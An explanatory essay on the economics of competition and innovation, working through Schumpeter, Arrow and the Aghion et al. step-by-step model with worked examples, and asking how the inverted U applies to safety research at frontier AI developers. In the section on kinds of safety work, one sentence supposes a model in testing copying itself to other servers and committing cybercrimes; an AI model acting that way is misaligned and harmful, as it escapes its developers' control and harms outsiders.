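# The inverted U between competition and innovation, and whether it holds for AI safety research

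## What competition, innovation and safety research mean here

The inverted-U hypothesis in economics is that firms innovate most when competition between them is moderate. On a graph, innovation rises to a peak as competition increases and then falls, like an upside-down U. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues gave the hypothesis its best-known form in *Competition and Innovation* (2005).

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spend money on making those systems more powerful and on research meant to stop them from doing harm. If innovation peaks at intermediate competition, does safety research at these companies peak there too? Economists who study innovation have often held that competition encourages it, at least up to a point, while theories of AI races mostly predict that competitive pressure makes developers faster and less careful.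 *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, cites both literatures. Whether they conflict depends a good deal on definitions, because "competition" and "safety research" each cover several things that can move in opposite directions.

### Schumpeter and Arrow

The argument about competition and innovation is much older than the inverted U. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter looked at the goods in a worker's budget, asked where progress had been most conspicuous, and traced it to large firms rather than to firms in comparatively free competition. He argued that a big firm has easier access to finance and can use methods that a crowd of small ones cannot. It also has some protection from imitators. Investment in an untried product takes time to pay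 off, and if imitators could enter the market on the first day, the price would drop before the firm had recovered what it spent. He therefore compared patents, secrecy and even deliberate restriction of output to the brakes on a car, which allow it to go faster. He called perfect competition, in which no seller is large enough to influence the price, "not only impossible but inferior".

In Schumpeter's account, even a monopolist had to fear the next technology and usually kept its position only by staying alert. But Econlib's short biographical article *Joseph Schumpeter* notes that he never made clear whether monopoly itself spurs innovation or only the prospect of gaining one does. Most economists accept the second view.

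Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. He compared what a cost-saving invention would be worth to a monopolist with what it would be worth to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Suppose the monopolist earns 400 a year and would earn 900 with the cheaper method. The invention is worth only 500 a year to it, because the new profit replaces the old one. The inventor has no old profit to lose, and can collect the full 900 in royalties if the saving is large enough to make the old method useless. If the saving is smaller, the royalty is capped below 900 because firms can go back to the old method. Arrow proved that the inventor still gains more than the monopolist, because a monopolist limits output to keep its price up and so makes the saving on fewer units.

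The economist Jean Tirole later named this drag on the monopolist the replacement effect, as Gilbert (2006) recounts in the survey *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*. Gilbert also notes that Arrow's result applies to cheaper ways of making the same product, and assumes that the inventor can stop others from using the idea without paying. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that for new products the ranking can reverse, giving the monopolist the stronger reason to invent. A monopolist with an old and a new product can sell each to different buyers and earn more from both, whereas a newcomer has to sell the new product against the old one. This matters for AI because much of the competition among developers is over better models, not only cheaper ones.

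*Competition and Innovation* (Shapiro 2012), which shares its main title with the study by Aghion and colleagues, argues that Arrow's and Schumpeter's positions are compatible. Arrow focused on what a firm earns before it innovates, since a firm with few sales has more to gain. Schumpeter focused on what it earns afterwards, since firms invest little if imitators take the reward at once. The incentive to innovate depends on both, because it is the incremental profit, meaning profit after the innovation minus profit before it. Tougher competition can lower either profit, and Aghion and colleagues built their formal model around which one it lowers more.

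Shapiro cautions that one of Schumpeter's reasons, that only large established firms can finance research, is much weaker now that venture capital and other markets will fund small ones. Schumpeter's point about keeping the gains still holds.

### Three ways to measure competition

Competition here means product market competition, which is the extent to which rivals hold down each other's profits. Economists cannot observe this directly, so they infer it from things they can measure.

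One is the profit margin. The Lerner index is the share of the price that is margin over cost:

L = (P − C) / P

where P is the price and C is the marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. A firm that sells for 100 what costs it 70 to make has a Lerner index of 0.3. Company accounts do not show marginal cost, so Aghion and colleagues approximated the index by taking operating profit, subtracting an estimated cost of capital, and dividing by sales. They averaged the result across the firms in an industry and subtracted the average from one. On the scale this produces, a value of 1 means perfect competition, with price equal to cost, and lower values mean that firms have some power over their prices.

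Competition can also be measured by the number of firms or their market shares. These measures are easy to understand, but they require deciding where the market ends. Aghion and colleagues preferred profit margins for that reason. Many of the British companies they studied sold abroad, so a company's share of British sales could be a very poor measure of the competition it faced.

The third is the technological gap between firms. In a level, or neck-and-neck, industry, the main firms have equally good technology, while in an unlevel industry one firm leads and another lags. The gap is distinct from pressure on profits, since of two industries with identical margins, one can be level and the other unlevel. Any description of competition should include the gap because the same pressure may affect a firm that is level with its rival differently from one that is behind.

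The measures can disagree. In an invented example, three firms run a cartel and all charge 100. One produces at a cost of 50 and the other two at 80, so their margins are 50, 20 and 20 per cent, an average of 30 per cent. A competition authority breaks up the cartel. The efficient firm cuts its price to 79, and the other two leave because they cannot cover their costs. Buyers now pay 21 per cent less, and the remaining firm cannot raise its price above 80 without giving the others a reason to return. But the number of firms has fallen from three to one and the average margin has risen to about 37 per cent, which would both indicate weaker competition. The technological gap, measured by the best firm's cost advantage, has not changed.

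Boone, van Ours and van der Wiel (2007), in *How (not) to measure competition*, describe this mechanism and propose a different measure, the percentage by which a firm's profit falls when its costs rise by one per cent. The tougher the competition, the larger this fall. They found that margins usually agree with this measure, but that the two can differ in markets with few firms and high concentration. Boone (2008), in *Competition*, showed from theory alone that margins and concentration can each rise or fall when competition intensifies. *How to measure competition*, in Works in Progress, raises the simpler objection that a high margin may just be the reward for making something better. Frontier AI has few firms, and many of them are spending heavily to make something better, so margins there need particularly careful interpretation.

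### Frontier developers and their research

A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability available. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose systems as able to perform a wide variety of tasks, and sorts their risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) treats Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as arguably the leading developers. The leaders change over time, and companies just below the top matter too, since a firm that is slightly behind may face the most competitive pressure.

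Capability research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, and safety research is work that makes them less likely to harm users or anyone else. Delaney and colleagues studied a narrower subject, technical research on avoiding large-scale misuse and accidents.

Delaney and colleagues say there is "no clear boundary" between the two. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made models much more likely to give useful replies. An AI company could honestly record the same project under either heading, which makes it hard for outsiders to measure safety spending.

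### Three kinds of safety work

A better way to divide the subject is to ask who benefits from the work, because that largely decides who will pay for it.

Some safety work improves the product for its buyer. It reduces errors, such as hallucinations (invented facts), and makes a system harder to misuse, for instance by tricking a company's customer-service assistant into disclosing private records. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that this kind of safety is hard to separate from product quality. Trout works for a company that insures AI and wants more insurance, but this argument favours the market. A developer that solved hallucinations would gain a substantial advantage, so fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in solving them. The argument assumes that buyers can tell a safer product from a less safe one, and firms tend to take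 too little care when buyers cannot.

Other safety work protects people who are not customers. Trout's example is a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to other servers and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Safeguards against customers who want help with an attack also belong here, since they restrict the buyer to protect outsiders. Buyers pay little or nothing extra for this work, and the pressure on developers comes from law, regulators and fear of a damaged reputation. Trout argues that commercial pressure is weakest for rare catastrophes, because preventing an uncertain and distant accident gives a developer no reliable advantage over rivals this year. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A coding assistant that introduces a fault into one customer's systems may cause shutdowns for millions of people who never bought the assistant.

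The remaining kind is general knowledge about alignment, or how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Examples include methods for reading a model's internal workings and ways of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors. Any rival can use such knowledge once it is out. Arrow noted in the same 1962 paper that using information tends to reveal it, and that employees take it with them when they change firms. He wrote that basic research, whose only use is as an input to further research, is "especially unlikely to be rewarded". A firm can profit from such research by keeping others from using it, but this slows research as a whole.

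According to Gilbert's survey, competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when an innovator has exclusive rights to its discovery, but generally weakens it when rivals can use the same technology, because each firm then gets a smaller part of the benefit. More competition might therefore encourage a company to work on reducing hallucinations, since customers notice the improvement and the company can partly keep its methods to itself, but discourage work on alignment methods that everyone will soon share. Even within one company, there may be no single curve relating competition to safety research.

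Benefits can also spill over through the product itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a provider whose spending on safety benefits all the firms that use its system. Competition among those firms pushes them to compete on safety as well, but it also lowers the profits they would use to pay for it. More competition may therefore raise or lower total safety investment.

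Delaney and colleagues note that all three companies they studied were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks. The researchers left those values out of their analysis because it is unclear how such values translate into research priorities, and because rising financial stakes may make the companies more profit-driven. That seems a reasonable simplification, but an account based on incentives could underestimate how much safety research a committed developer does.

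### The amount and the share

A developer's safety research can be measured by its absolute amount, in money, staff or computing time, or by the safety share, which is the part of the developer's total research resources that goes to safety. One measure can rise while the other falls.

Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, 10 of them on safety. A strong rival appears, investors put in more money, and the developer grows to 300 researchers, with 20 on safety. The number of safety researchers has doubled, but their share of the total has fallen from 10 per cent to under 7. Suppose instead that the rival takes the developer's customers, and the developer shrinks to 60 researchers, with 9 on safety. The number has fallen, but the share has risen to 15 per cent. In both cases, whether competition increased safety research depends on whether we measure the number or the share.

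Whether the amount of safety research or its share of all research matters more probably depends on the work. General knowledge about alignment accumulates, and one good method can be used on many models, so the amount is the more natural measure. Protecting outsiders takes continuing work, because each new ability may need its own tests and safeguards. If the number of safety staff doubles while capability research triples, they may still fall behind, so the share is the more useful measure for that work.

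Some of the theory on AI races assumes a fixed pool of resources, so the amount spent on safety and its share of the total must rise or fall together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety toward speed. If competition also brings new money into the industry, the share can fall while the amount rises.

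The inverted U is a claim about the amount of innovation. Aghion and colleagues measured innovation mainly by counting firms' patents, weighted by citations from later patents. That measure doesn't show how a firm divides its research among different purposes. Even if total research at AI companies followed the curve exactly, the share devoted to safety could rise, fall or stay the same as competition increased.

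## Why competition spurs level rivals and discourages laggards

*Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) reports that the early models of growth through innovation all predicted that more competition means less innovation. The 2005 study, which Griffith co-wrote, reached a different answer mainly because its innovators are firms already in the industry, not outsiders as in the early models. Competition can cut the profits these firms earn now.

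### When every innovator is an outsider

The best-known early model is the one Aghion and Howitt published in 1992, for which they shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (Nobel Prize, 2025) describes it as a ladder. The company at the top holds a patent on the best version of a product and can charge more than the product costs to make. The patent stops others from copying that version but not from inventing a better one, and when somebody does, the company at the top loses its market. Economists call this creative destruction.

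In this model, companies spend more on research when they expect to stay at the top longer, because the research is then more rewarding. But the more they all spend, the sooner the next invention arrives and the shorter their stay becomes. Spending settles at the level where these two effects balance.

In these models, tougher competition forces the company at the top to charge less or lets imitators catch up with it sooner. This reduces the reward for reaching the top, so research falls. Nothing offsets this fall, because the outsiders who do the research earn nothing until they succeed and so have no current profit for competition to cut. Competition therefore slows growth, while strong patents help it by protecting the reward.

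Arrow's replacement effect implies that the leading company does no research. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) objects that most real innovation happens in industries with several firms, all of which already earn profits. In that case, a firm's incentive to innovate depends on how much innovating would increase its profit, rather than on the total profit it would earn if it succeeded.

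Economists also argued that competition disciplines managers. Owners cannot watch everything their managers do, and a manager in a protected market can take things easy. In Oliver Hart's 1983 model, managers mainly want to keep their jobs, and competition makes them work harder because it brings bankruptcy closer. Aghion and colleagues found that this effect could not produce an inverted U by itself. Competition still reduces innovation if most managers care enough about profit, and always increases it if most care only about survival.

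### Two firms, at most one step apart

The 2005 model describes an economy of many industries, each with two firms that make identical products using only labour. An innovation multiplies each worker's output by γ (gamma), a number greater than one. If γ is 1.25, an innovation raises output per worker by 25 per cent and cuts the firm's cost per unit from, say, 100 to 80.

The two firms are either level or one technological step apart, with a leader and a laggard. The gap never exceeds one step because, by assumption, when a leader innovates again, the laggard immediately learns the leader's previous technology. Profits in the model depend only on the gap, so a leader would gain nothing from research and does none.

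Any other firm chooses a research rate, n, which is its chance of moving up one step per unit of time. At a rate of 0.25 a year, success takes four years on average. Research at rate n costs n²/2, so doubling the rate quadruples the cost. In the 1992 model, doubling research only doubles its cost, and outsiders do all of it. With the steeper cost in the newer model, the first small amount of research costs very little, so two rivals will both do some.

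A laggard can also catch up without research by copying the leader's current technology, which happens at rate h. Its total rate of catching up is n + h, but it pays only for n. The rate h is high when patents are weak or secrets leak easily.

Customers spend a fixed amount on each industry's products, which Aghion and colleagues set at 1. Consider a leader with a unit cost of 80 and a laggard with a unit cost of 100. The leader charges a fraction under 100 and takes all the customers, since the laggard cannot go lower without making a loss. Of every 100 that the leader receives, 80 covers its costs and 20 is profit. In general, a leader earns

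π₁ = 1 − 1/γ

and a laggard earns nothing.

Two level firms have the same costs. If they compete as hard as they can, each undercuts the other until the price equals cost, and neither makes a profit. If they collude perfectly, each gets half of what a single leader would earn. To cover everything in between, the model gives each level firm a profit of π₀ = επ₁, where ε (epsilon) can be anything from zero to one half. Competition is then

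Δ = 1 − ε

which runs from 0.5, when level firms collude perfectly, to 1, when they do not collude at all.

Competition thus directly changes only the profit of a level firm, since leaders earn π₁ and laggards earn nothing whatever the value of Δ. A level firm gives up this profit when it moves ahead, and a laggard gains it by catching up. When competition cuts this profit, level firms have more reason to innovate and laggards have less.

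The extra profit from getting ahead is π₁ − π₀, which equals Δπ₁. The extra profit from catching up is π₀, which equals (1 − Δ)π₁. These add up to π₁, so tougher competition does not reduce the total reward for moving from behind to the front, but shifts part of it from catching up to getting ahead.

### What it is worth to be ahead, level or behind

A firm that thinks ahead will also consider where each position can lead. A laggard that catches up can then try to take the lead, and a leader knows that its lead may not last. Aghion and colleagues handle this with Bellman equations, a standard tool for decisions that unfold over time. They put a value on each position: V₁ for leading, V₀ for being level and V₋₁ for lagging. The yearly return on a position must equal the profit it brings now, plus or minus the expected change in value from moving to another position. With r as the interest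 rate, n₀ as the research rate of a level firm and n₋₁ as that of a laggard, the equation for a leader is

rV₁ = π₁ − (n₋₁ + h)(V₁ − V₀)

In words, a leader earns its profit, minus the chance that the laggard catches up multiplied by what the leader would then lose.

For a laggard, the equation is

rV₋₁ = (n₋₁ + h)(V₀ − V₋₁) − n₋₁²/2

A laggard has no profit. It has the chance of catching up multiplied by what it would gain, minus the cost of its research.

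For a level firm, it is

rV₀ = π₀ + n₀(V₁ − V₀) − n₀(V₀ − V₋₁) − n₀²/2

A firm level with its rival earns its profit, plus the gain from pulling ahead times the chance that its research succeeds, minus the loss from falling behind times the chance that its rival succeeds first, minus the cost of research. The copying rate does not appear because neither firm is ahead, so there is nothing to copy.

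Each firm increases its research until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. If research at rate n costs n²/2, the firm chooses n equal to the value of success. So n₀ = V₁ − V₀ for a level firm, and n₋₁ = V₀ − V₋₁ for a laggard. Anything that makes the next step more valuable increases the research rate by the same amount.

### The two effects

These equations have a simple solution if the interest rate is zero. For a level firm they reduce to

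n₀²/2 + hn₀ = Δπ₁

The right-hand side is the extra profit from getting ahead. The term hn₀ allows for the risk that the laggard will copy the new leader and end its lead. The laggard's own research does not appear, which may seem odd, since a leader has good reason to fear it. But a level firm has equal reason to fear the research of its rival. The expected loss is n₋₁ × n₀ in both cases, so it cancels out when the firm compares the two positions. Solving for n₀ gives the first result:

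n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h

Competition, Δ, appears once, with a plus sign, so level firms do more research when competition is tougher. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. A larger innovation also increases research, because it raises π₁. A higher copying rate reduces research, because leads do not last as long.

For a laggard, the equations reduce to

n₋₁²/2 + (h + n₀)n₋₁ = (1 − Δ)π₁ + n₀²/2

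The right-hand side is what the laggard gains by catching up. It gets the profit of a level firm, and it also gets the opportunity to compete for the lead, which is worth n₀²/2. (Research at rate n₀ brings an expected gain of n₀ × n₀ and costs half of that.) On the left-hand side, h and n₀ both hold research back. The laggard may catch up for free if it waits, and even if it catches up through its own research, its rival may soon move ahead again. The solution is

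n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀

Δ affects this formula only through n₀. When competition raises n₀, the square root grows, but by less than the increase in n₀, which the formula subtracts, so laggards do less research. This is the Schumpeterian effect, also called rent dissipation. The logic is close to that of the 1992 model. Like an outsider, a laggard has no profit to lose, so competition mostly reduces what it can win. In the 2005 model, competition also makes the laggard's rival quicker to pull away again.

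### A worked example

Suppose that γ is 1.25, so that a leader earns 0.2, and that the copying rate h is 0.2.

| Competition (Δ) | Extra profit from getting ahead | Extra profit from catching up | Research by each level firm (n₀) | Research by a laggard (n₋₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

When level firms collude perfectly, each step up is worth the same 0.10 in extra profit. As collusion disappears, the extra profit from getting ahead doubles, but the research rate of level firms rises by only 60 per cent, because research gets steeply more expensive as firms do more of it and copying still limits how long a lead lasts. If the unit of time is a year, a level firm would take about three and a half years on average to succeed at the lower rate and just over two at the higher one.

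The laggard's research falls by a little over a third. When copying is included, its average time to catch up rises from about 2.3 years to 2.9. Even at the highest level of competition, when catching up brings no profit, the laggard keeps doing research because it has to draw level before it can lead, and the advantage of leading over being level is then at its greatest.

The result does not depend on a zero interest rate. At 5 per cent, research by level firms rises from 0.26 to 0.43 over the same range, and research by laggards falls from 0.22 to 0.12. Aghion and colleagues also checked by simulation that their results hold with a positive rate.

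In the example, when competition is toughest, level firms earn nothing but spend about 0.11 a year on research, which is more than half of a leader's profit. Laggards always spend on research too, and they earn nothing at any level of competition. The money has to come from lenders or investors who are willing to wait, and the model sets no limit on how much they will provide. Where outside finance is hard to get, the escape-competition effect should be weaker than the formula implies at the highest level of competition, because level firms then have the least money of their own and the most reason to spend on research.

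### The assumptions that matter most

The model assumes that more competition means less collusion between level firms. This assumption fits a competition authority breaking up cartels better than it fits customers comparing products more carefully or switching suppliers more easily, which would affect leaders and laggards as well. Aghion and colleagues proved that, within the model, one minus the industry's average Lerner index always rises with Δ, the model's measure of competition, so they could use profit margins to stand in for Δ in real data.

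In their paper from 2000, Aghion, Harris and colleagues had modelled competition the other way, as the ease with which customers substitute one firm's product for the other's. Tougher competition can then increase a leader's profit, because customers move more readily to the cheaper seller. As in the later model, a level firm's extra profit from moving ahead keeps rising as competition increases. But a laggard's extra profit from catching up is highest at an intermediate level of competition. If customers hardly care which product is cheaper, a firm with high costs earns as much as its rival and has no reason to catch up. If customers care only about price, a firm that catches up starts a price war and gains nothing. For a laggard with twice its rival's costs, the extra profit peaks at about a tenth of the industry's revenue, when competition is fairly strong but not complete. In this model,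 more competition therefore discourages laggards only once competition is already intense.

The same paper also dropped the limit of one step, so leaders can extend their lead and have a reason to keep doing research. Aghion and colleagues knew this when they imposed the limit in 2005, but explained that without it they could not write down exact formulas for research, and so could not prove that an inverted U exists. The limit makes the model solvable on paper but leaves out an important kind of behaviour. Griffith and Van Reenen recount a reason that Gilbert and Newbery gave in 1982 for a monopolist to innovate more than a newcomer. If the newcomer succeeds, the two firms together earn less than the monopolist did alone, so the monopolist has more to lose than the newcomer has to gain. A leader in the 2005 model cannot act on this motive, because no amount of research would keep the laggard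 from catching up.

The model also rules out leapfrogging, so a laggard must draw level before it can lead. If a laggard could move straight into the lead, it would compare its current profit of zero with a leader's profit of π₁, which competition does not affect in the 2005 model. The discouraging effect would then be weaker, and might disappear.

The size of both effects depends on how easily firms can copy each other. In the worked example, under the toughest competition, level firms research at a rate of 0.63 with no copying (h = 0), 0.46 at a copying rate of 0.2, and 0.31 at a copying rate of 0.5. Laggards also do less research when copying is easy, because they can wait to copy for free. At a copying rate of 0.5 and the same level of competition, their research rate is only 0.06, although they catch up sooner on average than at a copying rate of 0.2.

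The most restrictive assumption is probably that each industry has two firms. *Stepwise Innovation by an Oligopoly* (Gilbert, Riis and Riis, 2017) extends the model to any number. With several level firms, any one that moves ahead turns all the others into laggards. Under the profit rules of the 2005 model, level firms share a pot of profit, so when there are more of them, each earns less and has more to gain by moving ahead. A laggard earns less by catching up with several firms than with one, but it then has a stronger reason to try for the lead, so the net effect on its research is uncertain.

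Gilbert and colleagues found that adding rivals and toughening competition between a fixed number of rivals can have opposite effects on innovation, though both could count as "more competition". They simulated industries in which laggards get no help from copying the leader's present technology. With two firms, a large increase in the toughness of competition lowered the overall rate of innovation by about 10 per cent, but adding more firms raised it.

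The result also depends on whether the firms' products differ. When products were identical, as in the 2005 model, more rivals usually meant more innovation in these simulations. When customers saw the products as partial substitutes, innovation was highest with three firms under moderate competition and with five under intense competition. A merger from three such firms to two lowered innovation by about 16 per cent under moderate competition and about 20 per cent under intense competition. Frontier AI is probably closer to this second case, because it has at least three leading developers and their models differ. The number of developers and how intensely they compete therefore need to be considered separately.

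## How the two effects combine into an inverted U

Tougher competition speeds up research in level industries and slows it down in unlevel ones. The 2005 model has a peak because industries keep moving between these two states, and competition changes how long they stay in each. Opposite effects alone would not guarantee a peak, because a steady rise and a steady fall add up to a straight line.

### Moving between the two states

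An unlevel industry becomes level when its laggard catches up, through research or copying, at the rate n₋₁ + h. A level industry becomes unlevel when either of its two firms innovates. Each firm innovates at the rate n₀, so the industry becomes unlevel at the rate 2n₀.

Let μ₁ (mu) be the share of industries that are unlevel and μ₀ the share that are level. If very few industries were unlevel, few could become level, while many level ones would become unlevel, so the unlevel share would grow. It stops growing when equal numbers move in each direction:

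μ₁(n₋₁ + h) = 2μ₀n₀

Economists call this balance a steady state. Individual industries still change all the time, but the shares do not. Because the two shares add up to one, the equation gives

μ₁ = 2n₀ / (2n₀ + n₋₁ + h)

Total innovation, I, is the average number of steps that the firms in an industry take per unit of time. It is the sum of the two flows, which are equal, so it is twice either one:

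I = 2μ₁(n₋₁ + h) = 4n₀(n₋₁ + h) / (2n₀ + n₋₁ + h)

Half of these steps are laggards catching up, and only the other half improve on the industry's best technology. *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?* (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2013) therefore calculates economic growth as half of I multiplied by the logarithm of γ, the size of an innovation.

The example from the previous section, in which a leader earns 0.2 and the copying rate is 0.2, gives these results:

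| Competition (Δ) | Steps per year in a level industry (2n₀) | Steps per year in an unlevel industry (n₋₁ + h) | Share of industries that are unlevel | Total innovation (I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 57% | 0.496 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 67% | 0.511 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 73% | 0.504 |

When competition is weakest, 57 of every 100 industries are unlevel and 43 are level. Each year, about 25 of the unlevel industries become level and about 25 of the level ones become unlevel.

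### The composition effect

The peak in the last column comes from the change in the shares of level and unlevel industries. If the unlevel share had stayed at 57 per cent, total innovation would have kept rising, from 0.496 to 0.594, a gain of 20 per cent, because the faster innovation in level industries outweighs the slower innovation in unlevel ones. But competition also moves industries out of the level state, where two firms are racing, into the unlevel state, where only the laggard does research. This composition effect cancels almost all of the gain, so total innovation ends at 0.504.

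The composition effect also strengthens as competition increases, because each industry that becomes unlevel reduces total innovation by more. At a Δ of 0.5, a level industry takes about a third more steps per year than an unlevel one. At a Δ of 1, it takes well over twice as many.

In every case where Aghion and colleagues' model produces a peak, at most about half of industries are level, even when competition is weakest. Their verbal explanation, that an industry spends most of its time in the level state when competition is weak, is therefore an overstatement. The important threshold is an unlevel share of two-thirds.

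### Where the peak lies

The two-thirds rule follows from how long an industry takes to go from level to unlevel and back. On average, the industry spends 1/(2n₀) years in the level state and 1/(n₋₁ + h) years in the unlevel state. Each round trip contains two steps, so total innovation is highest when the round trip is shortest.

In the example, raising Δ from 0.5 to 0.75 shortens the average level spell by about 0.42 years and lengthens the unlevel spell by about 0.31 years, so the round trip gets shorter. Raising Δ from 0.75 to 1 shortens the level spell by only 0.23 years and lengthens the unlevel spell by 0.28 years, so the round trip gets longer. The level spell shortens by less in the second step because level firms are already innovating quickly.

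To find the exact peak, write B for h² + 2π₁. The formula for a laggard's research then gives

n₋₁ + h = √(B + n₀²) − n₀

and the length of the round trip is

1/(2n₀) + (√(B + n₀²) + n₀)/B

A small increase in n₀ shortens the level spell at the rate 1/(2n₀²), which gets smaller as n₀ grows. It lengthens the unlevel spell at the rate (1 + n₀/√(B + n₀²))/B, which gets larger. The two rates can be equal at only one point, so there is only one peak. It lies at

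n₀ = √(B/3) = √((h² + 2π₁)/3)

At that point √(B + n₀²) equals 2n₀, so n₋₁ + h equals n₀. Total innovation therefore peaks where a laggard catches up as fast as each level firm moves ahead. Either of two firms can end a tie, so an industry then leaves the level state twice as fast as it leaves the unlevel state, and two-thirds of industries are unlevel. In the example, the peak is at n₀ = 0.383, which corresponds to a Δ of almost exactly 0.75.

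### A very flat curve

In the example, total innovation rises by about 3 per cent and then falls by a little over 1 per cent as competition increases, although each level firm's research rate rises by 60 per cent over the same range. If the unit of time is a year, annual economic growth goes from 5.5 to 5.7 to 5.6 per cent. With a zero interest rate, whenever the model produces a peak, innovation at the peak is at most about 10 per cent higher than at the weakest competition and at most about 6 per cent higher than at the strongest. An interest rate of 5 per cent makes little difference in the example, with total innovation going from 0.464 to 0.480 to 0.471.

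The shape also depends on what counts as innovation. The formula for I includes steps that laggards take by copying. If we count only steps that come from research, the total in the example rises from 0.382 at a Δ of 0.5 to a peak of 0.383 at about 0.57, then falls to 0.358 at a Δ of 1, so almost the whole curve slopes downward. This matters when comparing the model with patent data, since a firm that copies its rival has nothing new to patent.

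### When innovation only rises or only falls

The peak exists only if competition can push n₀ past the value √(B/3). At the toughest competition, n₀ reaches √B − h. Innovation therefore has a falling side only if

√B − h > √(B/3)

which simplifies to

π₁ > 2.3h²

approximately. If a leader earns less than this, total innovation rises with competition throughout. An innovation then earns little relative to how easily rivals copy it. Level firms are slow to pull ahead and laggards soon catch up, so the unlevel share never reaches two-thirds.

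The opposite happens if π₁ is more than about 26.4h². Even at the weakest competition, more than two-thirds of industries are then unlevel, because leads are valuable and hard to copy. Total innovation falls with competition throughout. The table shows total innovation in all three cases, with π₁ still at 0.2:

| Copying rate (h) | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 0.75 | Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.479 | 0.457 | 0.434 |
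| 0.2 | 0.496 | 0.511 | 0.504 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.535 | 0.583 |

With this profit, the inverted U appears only at copying rates between about 0.09 and 0.29. If the unit of time is a year, a laggard that did no research would take between roughly 3.4 and 11.5 years on average to catch up by copying. The model therefore predicts an inverted U only for industries where copying is neither very easy nor very hard compared with the value of a lead.

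The table also shows that copying can increase total innovation. Although copying discourages level firms, it returns industries to the level state, where two firms compete to move ahead. When competition is toughest, total innovation is 0.434 with no copying, reaches about 0.59 at a copying rate of 0.6, and falls to 0.36 at a rate of 2. Aghion and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2000 paper, where a little copying almost always raised growth and very easy copying brought it close to zero.

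### Two further predictions

Other mechanisms can also produce an inverted U, so finding one in the data would not be enough to show that this model is right. Aghion and colleagues therefore derived two further predictions to test.

In the model, the average technological gap widens as competition increases, because level firms pull ahead sooner and laggards take longer to catch up. The gap is either zero or one step, so its average equals the share of industries that are unlevel, which rises from 57 to 73 per cent in the example. Laggards never leave, even though they sell nothing, so competition affects the gap only through research. If it also drove out the least efficient firms, the gap might narrow.

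The other prediction is that in industries that are level more of the time, the peak is higher and occurs at a higher level of competition. Aghion and colleagues proved this by comparing industries with different copying rates. In the example, raising the copying rate h from 0.15 to 0.25 moves the peak from a Δ of 0.63 to 0.88 and raises total innovation there from 0.500 to 0.524.

The proof works only if copying is why some industries are more level than others. Industries can also be more level because each innovation is smaller, which makes firms less eager to pull ahead. Reducing π₁ from 0.2 to 0.15 while keeping the copying rate at 0.2 makes more industries level and moves the peak to the right, to a Δ of 0.83, but lowers it to 0.449. A test that compares level and unlevel industries without accounting for why they differ could therefore find a lower peak in the more level group even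 if the model were correct.

### What happens without the one-step limit

The falling side of the inverted U depends heavily on the assumption that a leader does no research. In Aghion and colleagues' 2000 version of the model, which has no one-step limit, an unlevel industry still improves its best technology, so it matters less if competition makes more industries unlevel. For most of the values they tried, growth rose with competition up to maximum competition, and an inverted U appeared only in some cases.

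Griffith and Van Reenen describe two later extensions with broadly similar results. Hashmi (2013) also allowed gaps of more than one step, and found that as competition increased, innovation could rise, fall or follow an inverted U, depending on how close the firms in an industry were to each other. Beneito, Rochina-Barrachina and Sanchis (2017) added the threat of bankruptcy, which gives laggards a reason to innovate when competition intensifies. In their model, innovation either rises throughout or follows an inverted U.

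### Other routes to an inverted U

Aghion and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they knew of no earlier model that predicted an inverted U. Delbono and Lambertini (2022), in *Innovation and product market concentration*, point out that Kamien and Schwartz had suggested one in 1976. In that model, firms decide how fast to pursue a patent, and more competition makes it more likely that another firm will get the patent first.

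Delbono and Lambertini derive an inverted U from a single race among firms that start with the same costs. Each firm chooses how much to spend on research until one of them finds a cheaper production method. The winner keeps the method permanently, and the losers stay in business with their old costs. They measure competition by the number of firms, each of which chooses how much to produce. A firm has two reasons to spend on research. It would earn more by winning than it earns now, and more than it would earn if a rival won.

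Adding firms to the race means more firms do research, but each gets a smaller share of the market. If research is productive and the cost saving is only 1% of the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the original cost, total research spending peaks at about 0.12 a year with three firms, compared with 0.10 with two and 0.08 with ten. If the saving is half of that gap, the prize is so large that total spending rises with every additional firm.

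They also report that if research is unproductive or firms are impatient, total spending falls steadily as the number of firms grows. This result seems to come from an algebra mistake, because their formula for this case implies that a monopolist's spending grows without limit as its research becomes useless. Directly solving their condition for the best level of spending, with the same numbers, again gives a peak at three firms.

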